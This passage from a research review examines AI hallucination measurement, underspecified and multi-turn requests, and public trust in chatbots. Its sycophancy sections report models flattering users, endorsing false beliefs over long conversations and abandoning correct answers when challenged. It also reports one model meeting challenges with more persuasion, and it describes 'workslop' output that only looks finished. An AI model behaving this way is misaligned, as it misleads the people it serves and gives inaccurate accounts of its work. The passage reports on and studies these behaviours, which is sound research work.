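SAFE reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim if the evidence is deep inside a document. HalluHard's judge opens the document and does better, but it still disagreed with the students about whether the source supported the claim in about one case in eight. If the judge were wrong every time they disagreed, and always in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The errors probably cancel out in part. But a gap of a few points between two models on this test is weak evidence of a real difference, especially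 since the students checked only ten replies, all on research questions.

The grader's first step, dividing a text into parts, can also be unstable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested language models on a related task, identifying the structure of a prompt. In 72% of the combinations tested, repeated runs didn't all produce the same set of parts. The overlap between runs ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. Extracting factual claims may be more or less stable than this, which a tester could check by running the extraction twice.

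Changing the grader can change a model's score even if the model itself stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the automatic checks in its tests to a newer model, chosen for its agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 points. The index combines several tests, so scores on an individual test could have changed more.

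Another problem is contamination, where a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the test. Artificial Analysis can check for this because it keeps some of its AA-Omniscience questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.991). If models had memorised the published answers, they should have done better on the public questions, so contamination doesn't seem to be a problem for this test so far.

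SimpleQA's questions, unlike HalluHard's obscure ones, may be too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of them correctly. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are probably faulty, so a model could hardly score much higher. Differences between models that score this high may reflect mistakes in the test.

Developers' own figures need the same scrutiny, since a developer can choose the test. The 1% for the GPT-5 family comes from OpenAI, and the web covers LongFact's topics extensively. A reported reduction can also be misleading if the developer builds the test from prompts on which an older model hallucinated. Suppose a model gives a false answer to a random 10% of prompts each time it runs. If its developer collected the prompts it failed on and ran the same model on them again, it would fail on only about 10% of them. The developer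 could then announce that hallucinations had fallen by 90%, although the model hadn't changed. Real errors aren't this random, but many do vary between attempts. A fair comparison would run both models on a fresh sample of prompts.

### Testing old findings on new models

The best evidence that newer models behave differently comes from repeating old experiments. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026, and classed the finding as expired if a fifth or less remained.

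By this rule, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted, and three (6%) had become stronger, including one about praise that follows the user's preferences.

Invented references are among the expired findings. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation, though some other models still invent them. A finding can count as expired under the rule even if the effect hasn't fallen to zero. If the effect is the share of fake citations, a rate of up to 11% could still count as expired.

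This seems to conflict with HalluHard, in which Claude Opus 4.5 got 38.6% of its references wrong without web search, but the two tests set different tasks. In a literature review, the model can choose which works to cite and stick to famous ones. HalluHard's questions are about particular, often obscure papers, and every claim needs a source. The models in the re-test were also newer. A model could produce a flawless reading list and still invent a reference when a user asks for evidence on a narrow point.

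Other findings about false statements have weakened, but models still sometimes invent the names of software packages and hallucinate in niche fields. The re-test therefore supports the claim that fake references have largely disappeared, but not that models have stopped stating falsehoods. A check for fake references would also miss cases where a model misreports a real paper, which were the larger problem in HalluHard.

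The analysis hasn't been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, argues that months of review would probably have left it out of date by publication. That is a fair point, but without review, readers have to rely on the researchers' own checks.

The total number of fabricated references can rise even if models invent fewer per answer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s coverage, cites Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University. He points out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If models invented references a tenth as often but people used the models twenty times as much, the number of fabricated references would double.

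### Comparing results over time

Comparisons between old and new models are most reliable when the models answer the same questions under the same conditions and the same grader marks their answers. HalluHard does this for the models it covers. Without web search or reasoning, GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, and its rate was lower in all four subjects.

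On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate of 50%, according to The Decoder. Both rates use the same denominator, so the newer model was more willing to abstain or better at judging when to.

Scores from version 1 and version 1.1 aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed. The effect on the hallucination rate should be smaller. Suppose the company removed 20 questions that model A had answered correctly. Its 45 wrong answers would rise from 45% to 56% of all questions, but they would still be 90% of the questions it didn't get right.

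The change of version also made the test harder by removing easy questions, so it can't explain why the best net score rose from 13 at the launch in November 2025 to 54 a year later. Over the same period, the share of all questions that the leading model got wrong fell from about 40% to about 5%. This is strong evidence of progress on factual questions answered from memory, even if the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

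Comparing results from different tests is much less reliable. The best hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, below 4%, are a small fraction of those that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020. Models have surely improved at summarising, but the comparison can't show by how much, because the tests differ in their documents, instructions and rules for what counts as a hallucination.

Error rates also depend on the settings used in a test. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that adding one instruction can multiply a model's wrong answers, so a developer who rewrites a prompt between two reports could greatly raise or lower the error rate. For the same reason, web search and reasoning effort need to be the same in both reports.

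Researchers often can't repair a poor comparison later, because developers withdraw old models. Ten of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were no longer available by 17 August 2026. Queen and Zou faced the same limit. The oldest model they tested came out in July 2024, so the 55% figure for GPT-3.5 had to come from the original paper.

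## Why fluent answers miss what people want

Newer models state fewer falsehoods, but a true answer can still miss what the person wanted. Much of the evidence points to two causes. First, requests often leave out something the answer depends on, and models tend to guess it instead of asking. Second, training rewards replies that people like when they read them, which aren't always the replies that serve them best.

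### What requests leave out

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for documents over many steps and then write a long report with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent, and picked out the cases where someone reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the first had lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference such as the criteria for a comparison; some lacked more than one.

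Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in questions from three existing tests. For example, "NSAIDs", a class of drugs, became "pain relievers". Three agents answered both the complete and the vaguer questions, and a language model scored all the answers against the complete questions. Answers to the vaguer questions fit the original need significantly worse, even when only the limits or technical terms were missing. But the share of citations that supported their claims hardly changed. With all of this information removed, it rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 points for another, and neither change was statistically significant.

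Wen and colleagues conclude that vague questions don't cause more hallucination, but this holds only for faithfulness to the cited documents, which they measured for two of the agents on two of the tests. The answers also fit what users wanted less well. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the scoring used details the agents had never received. But the agents also struggled to recognise that important information was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. Their search terms drew less on the user's question and more on what they had learned in training.

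Models differ widely in how often they ask about missing details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with details missing and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked questions first did so, on average, 43% to 50% of the way through the work, after they had already acted on many guesses.

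In *LHAW* (2026), missing details lowered agents' success on three tests, and letting them ask the user recovered part of the loss. On a test of repairing code, GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points by asking and solved 91% of the tasks within three attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing and stayed at 79%. But more questions aren't always better. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of trials but gained more per question than any other model. Every question takes some of the user's time, so a good assistant has to work out which missing detail would change the answer.

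*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work that included questioning a client. The researchers, some of whom work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, built 100 tasks from real software commissions that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start. That conversation was the starting point for two separate runs. In one, the agent built the software, which had to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted, and partly correct answers earned half marks.

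| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score for understanding the client |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

The weakest of the nine models passed 39% of the projects. Models that understood more requirements also delivered more working software (*r* = 0.89). The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a project fails if it fails a single test. A model with an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five only about half the time.

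Real commissions are probably harder than this simulation. The simulated client had a complete list of requirements and answered every question, and a second program checked its replies for accuracy. Li and colleagues also told the agents to clarify critical details, so the results measure how well the agents can ask questions, not how often they would ask without that instruction.

Missing details in questions can also distort tests of factual knowledge. The question in the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has no single answer unless the reader knows which championship and year it refers to. The paper's classifier labelled as underspecified about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, which several hallucination studies use, and over half of those in the FRAMES test. Models did better when the researchers rewrote the questions to be specific but kept the same correct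 answers. Some of the errors that testers attributed to missing knowledge therefore came from interpreting the question differently from its author. For financial questions, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) computes a separate correct answer for each valid interpretation, so that a tester can distinguish a miscalculation from a correct answer to a question the user didn't mean.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

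People often supply the missing details bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come later, at most one per message. A model that answers from the rate and target before the melting is mentioned will say three hours, and then has to correct its answer to five.

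The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of correct results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Complete instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Querying a database | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
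| Issuing commands to other software | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Solving arithmetic problems | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

The middle column shows that splitting the instructions did not lose information. When the instructions were spread over several messages, scores across all models and tasks were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. This happened even though the models could try an answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

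Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable. Ability, measured as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So the models could often still do the task, but success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

One reason, according to Laban and colleagues, is that models propose a full solution too early, fill its gaps with assumptions, and then rely on it when new information arrives. Another is that they give too much weight to the first and last messages. Long replies add to the problem because they contain more assumptions, which a model can later treat as the user's own requirements. Reasoning models did no better than others, possibly because their replies were 33% longer on average.

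When the simulated user repeated all earlier details in every message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, still well below the 93.0% it scored with complete instructions in a single message. But users can only give complete instructions if they already know what they need to specify, and the junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often learned what to specify only after reading an answer.

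These models date from 2025 or earlier, but studies from 2026 still find the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, and that models with better scores on complete instructions didn't always have a smaller drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31%, then trained the models to handle such conversations, which recovered 75–100% of the loss. Scores on issuing commands to other software rose from 28–45% to 66–89%. The weakness therefore seems to come from what developers have trained models to do rather than from a fixed limit of the technology.

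### How approval becomes a reward

Post-training on human preferences can make a model favour pleasing replies even when no rater sets out to reward flattery. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).
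3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce replies with higher scores. A penalty, with strength β, discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of reply A over reply B are multiplied by e^((*r*A − *r*B)/β).

Suppose many people ask an assistant about their plans for a café. Some replies praise the plan, and others warn that the rent exceeds the expected income. Raters, who don't have to live with the result, pick the praise 60% of the time. The reward model learns a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the assistant originally wrote each kind of reply half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The assistant now praises the plan 98% of the time, although raters preferred praise only 60% of the time.

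The same calculation applies to anything that raters slightly favour, such as length, confident wording or neat formatting. Real training combines many signals and rarely reaches this optimum, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect. As in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the underlying weakness is that people judge a reply before they know whether it helped.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy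 in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Real users in a trial had favoured the version that OpenAI later withdrew, which shows that users' approval can be misleading. This account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem, because it comes from the company itself and the update changed several things at once.

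### How much models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what an asker had done or planned to do, using 3,027 requests for advice. People did so 39% of the time. According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase, because a chart caption in The Decoder puts the individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. If so, the models endorsed the asker nearly 90% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

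The rate covers only replies that gave an explicit verdict. The typical model gave one on about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

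Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people who received a sycophantic reply with those who received a disapproving one.

| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
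|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these results. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect.

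The main limitation is that the experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot only with one that disapproved of what the participant had done, and every participant got advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral condition because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that agreement and disapproval have different effects, but not whether talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than not talking to one.

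In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision with no chatbot, a standard chatbot, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The standard chatbot was biased towards the user, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 researchers who made forecasts, 82% had expected the opposite. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the bias rose to 59 percentage points and most of the shift away from initial leanings disappeared, but people's choices still weren't significantly more extreme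 than without a chat.

This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. More flattery made the advice less useful, but this harm didn't outweigh the benefit of the information. That may not hold for a quarrel with a friend, where a chatbot has only one side of the story and little information to add.

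### Where the tendency begins

If approval training were the only cause of sycophancy, base models shouldn't show it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

They gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model may keep its answer simply because it was very sure to begin with. They therefore measured two quantities:

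- The **gap** is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one: log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer).
- The **push** is how much the suggestion reduces that gap.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of about 2.1. A push of 1.6 won't change its answer, but it would change the answer of a model that started at 50% and 25%, where the gap is only 0.7. Post-training widened the gap by a factor of about two to twenty, so a released model can look more independent than its base model even when the push from the user's claim is just as large.

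Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The relative influence of different sources was also much the same in base models as in their post-trained versions, with a professor's statement, for example, having more effect than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons across the model families and four sets of questions, base and post-trained models agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this effect is hardly deference, though, because merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

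When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept it, but every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the user made the same suggestion before the model answered. Most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as weakly held ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

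Models' tendency to give way to an objection doesn't come only from training on human preferences. Tülu 3 models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and later training on human preferences reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2 models, the tendency grew at every stage of training. Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy partly because some measured deference to a claim in the prompt and others measured giving way to an objection.

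A much larger study complicates this division. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. They showed a model a short moral account and a verdict attributed to the model, then had the user disagree. They compared the results with those after a neutral remark, to account for verdicts the model would have changed anyway. In most lines, both deference and giving way were present before post-training, which then increased or decreased them. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Only 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had added instruction examples to the data, it raised the chance by 59 points.

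The two studies' results may differ because they set up the disagreement differently. Yao and colleagues let models defend their own answers and counted only the correct ones. Huang and Cai supplied the verdict, whether right or wrong, and a model may more readily drop a verdict it would never have given. The term "base model" is also less clear-cut if pretraining data includes instructions and conversations. Neither study supports the claim that approval training is the only cause.

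Post-training seems to determine which answers a model reverses when a user disagrees. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant share a Llama base model, but they responded differently to one of Huang and Cai's examples, in which a man has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the chance of a reversal rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. A test of one assistant is therefore a poor guide to another, even if they share a base model.

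### Whether sycophancy is increasing

Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that companies have little reason to stop because sycophancy encourages people to return. Direct measurements give this limited support. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy. Their participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which suggests that companies wouldn't gain by adding more flattery.

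However, Queen and Zou found that a related effect had grown stronger: praise that follows the user's preferences. That finding alone isn't enough to establish a general rise, but we can't rule one out from first replies to 60 messages, especially if the problem appears later in a conversation.

Long conversations reveal many more cases of models endorsing a user's false belief or stereotype. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who kept finding new arguments for such a view. The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the view after 5 and 25 turns.

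| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2–8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct position in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the final rates reflect a stress test more than everyday use. The results show that sycophancy persists in models from 2026, but not whether it is rising or falling, because Tang and colleagues didn't run the test on earlier generations.

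### Work that only looks finished

Polished AI output can mislead people other than the person who requested it. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review*. It refers to AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. For example, an employee might send a colleague a polished ten-page report on choosing a supplier that contains no recommendation. The colleague then has to work out what is missing and do the analysis the report seemed to contain.

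In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. The researchers used these answers and people's salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

These figures are weak evidence of the true cost. They depend on people's memory of lost time and guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. The survey also didn't measure how much time people lost to poor human-written work before AI, so we can't tell how much AI has added. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since it sells services to companies that worry about how their staff work together.

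The mechanism is still plausible. A carefully written report used to be a sign that somebody had spent time on the problem, but a model can now write one without that thought. Approval training does little to prevent this, because the ratings come from the person who requested the text, who may be pleased to have finished quickly. The recipient, who has to deal with the text's shortcomings, never rates it.

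Software offers firmer evidence because testers can run it, and a third of the best model's projects in *SWE-Clar* failed at least one test.

### Measuring whether an answer fits

Testing whether an answer fits what the user wanted requires knowing what that was. Wen and colleagues took this information from the complete version of a question, and Li and colleagues from a full list of a client's requirements. Both methods allow a precise score, but only because the researchers knew in advance what was wanted. In ordinary use, the developer has only the incomplete request and perhaps a rating.

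Ratings are easy to collect and capture preferences that no checklist contains, but people can rate a reply highly even when it leads to a worse outcome. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same source again. Yet these replies made them less willing to repair a relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the relationship, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

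Even these outcomes need interpretation. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, so a refusal to make amends was arguably a bad result. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked others into taking blame they didn't deserve.

Ratings and outcomes don't always conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, which also did more to broaden their view. This is possibly because they were making decisions about money and forecasts and wanted help to choose well, while someone describing a quarrel may partly want to hear that they behaved reasonably.

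A developer could reduce the conflict by asking for the rating later, once the user has cooked the meal, caught the train or submitted the report. Many users won't reply, and other events also affect the outcome. But later ratings would help developers find advice that seemed right until someone tried to follow it, which immediate ratings can't do.

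## What the public and experts see and expect

Surveys show what people think of AI systems after longer use, while a rating collected right after a reply shows only one person's reaction to that reply. Surveys can also compare the views of the public with those of AI experts. The two groups are similarly worried about inaccurate information but disagree about how helpful chatbots are.

### Doubts about accuracy

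The newest large survey covers only the public. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About half (49%) said they use chatbots. One reason Pew offered non-users for not using them was "I don't trust them to give accurate information", which 45% called a major reason and 30% a minor one. More non-users gave lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal information (54%) as a major reason.

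Chatbot users were more positive: 58% said that chatbots make them better informed, and only 10% said that chatbots make them less informed. This measures how informed people feel, and they could also feel informed after reading a false answer that sounds confident. Of all adults, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% of adults must read AI answers without using a chatbot.

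People can use AI more without trusting it more. In a 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, Quinnipiac University found that 51% use AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025. In the same poll, 21% trust AI-generated information "most of the time" or "almost always", while 76% trust it "sometimes" or "hardly ever". The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that trust is virtually unchanged since 2025, although its headline says trust fell. Trusting AI "sometimes" may be sensible, since a model can be reliable on capital cities and poor on obscure medical guidelines.

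The best comparison with experts comes from an older study, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and put similar questions to AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024.

| | Public | AI experts |
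|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Have used a chatbot | 33% | 98% |
| Chatbot users who found it extremely or very helpful | 33% | 61% |
| Chatbot users who found it not too or not at all helpful | 21% | 9% |

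("Highly concerned" combines "extremely" and "very" concerned.)

The experts were much more optimistic about AI but just as worried about inaccurate information, so people can evidently be optimistic about a technology without believing its answers are reliable. But the question was about people in general, so an expert may worry about other users while feeling able to spot errors themselves. Respondents may also have taken "inaccurate information" to include deliberate deception. One expert Pew interviewed was mainly concerned that AI allows misinformation on a much larger scale.

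The question about helpfulness comes closest to measuring maladapted outputs. Experts and the public answered it very differently, but their answers don't show why. Experts may write clearer prompts, choose more suitable tasks or simply like the technology more. They also weren't a random sample of the field. Two-thirds worked at colleges or universities, and Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who responded. The answers are two years old, and both chatbots and their users have changed since.

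### What people report meeting

Pew's questions about accuracy don't use the word "hallucination", so they can't show what the public means by it. Someone who reports an inaccurate answer may have seen an invented fact, an outdated one or a true statement they didn't believe.

The same problem affects a 2025 Pew survey about news. Among people who get news from chatbots, 59% of those under 30 said they at least sometimes see news they think is inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 or older. Media Confidential's *Pew Survey* (2025) interprets this as greater scepticism among the young. The gap could equally mean that younger people ask about different subjects, see more errors or recognise more of them. A researcher would need to check the answers each group received to distinguish between these explanations.

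People also can't report errors in AI text if they don't realise AI wrote it. In the 2024 survey, 79% of experts thought people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did.

### Whether people notice errors

Experiments suggest that people notice some false statements but miss many plausible ones. *Fakes of Varying Shades*, the 2024 study of warnings mentioned earlier, asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were true or contained minor or major hallucinations. On average, they rated the true answers highest and those with major hallucinations lowest. A warning that answers might be inaccurate helped people detect hallucinations without significantly lowering their trust in the true answers. However, participants who have just read a warning and been told to rate accuracy are probably more alert to errors than someone looking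 up a train time.

Confident wording also affects whether people agree with an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its errors. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. These results support Yona and colleagues' proposal that models should express uncertainty, though the exact wording seems to matter.

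*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Citations can persuade readers to trust an answer without checking it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This is worrying because the models tested in HalluHard often cited real papers for claims the papers didn't support.

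Whether people check AI output also depends on whether anyone expects them to. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios also reports a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. So even someone who suspects an error may not be able to resolve it by asking the same chatbot.

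### Separating supply from demand

These experiments concern what happens after a model has produced a falsehood. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that researchers should study this separately from how the falsehood arose. Shao uses two terms from communication research, "supply" for the production of false outputs and "demand" for how people interpret and react to them.

Shao identifies four problems on the supply side:

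- **Knowledge boundaries:** the system answers a question on which reliable human knowledge doesn't exist.
- **Data:** reliable knowledge exists, but the model has no access to it or learned from biased or poor material.
- **Opacity:** outsiders can't trace how the data and training led to a particular output.
- **Gatekeeping:** filters and fact-checkers miss subtle errors, and attempts to align a model with human values may reduce its factual precision.

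The framework compares the layers of this process to slices of Swiss cheese. A falsehood reaches the user when holes in the training data, the training process and the final checks line up.

The demand side has three levels. At the individual level, people may trust an answer because it is fluent and sounds authoritative. At the group level, communities may pass it on or reject it. At the institutional level, fact-checkers and the media, who developed many of their methods for human sources, have to deal with a claim that has no identifiable author or motive. Shao therefore treats hallucinations as a distinct kind of misinformation, using that word for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

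In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. Google could address the supply side by stopping its system from using satire as evidence. To study the demand side, researchers could test whether searchers believed the story and whether a warning would have led them to open the source. Success on one side doesn't guarantee success on the other, because people may check less as errors become rarer.

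The bee story was false, but the system seems to have reported what its source said, so whether the output counts as a hallucination depends on whether it is checked against the facts or against the source.

Shao describes the framework as provisional and accepts that its two sides overlap, because a vague prompt may help to produce a falsehood. Wen and colleagues' study gives that link little support, because vaguer questions hardly affected how faithful the answers were to their sources. Shao also calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable", but the theorems do not establish this for a system that can decline to answer. Shao says the hypothesis that hallucinations are especially persuasive still needs testing.

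The framework covers only inaccurate outputs, but the same division would also work for maladapted ones. A developer could study why a model recommended the 17:05 and, separately, why the traveller didn't notice the problem before she reached the stairs.

### Audits by journalists and doctors

Audits use specialists, rather than ordinary readers, to check every answer. The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

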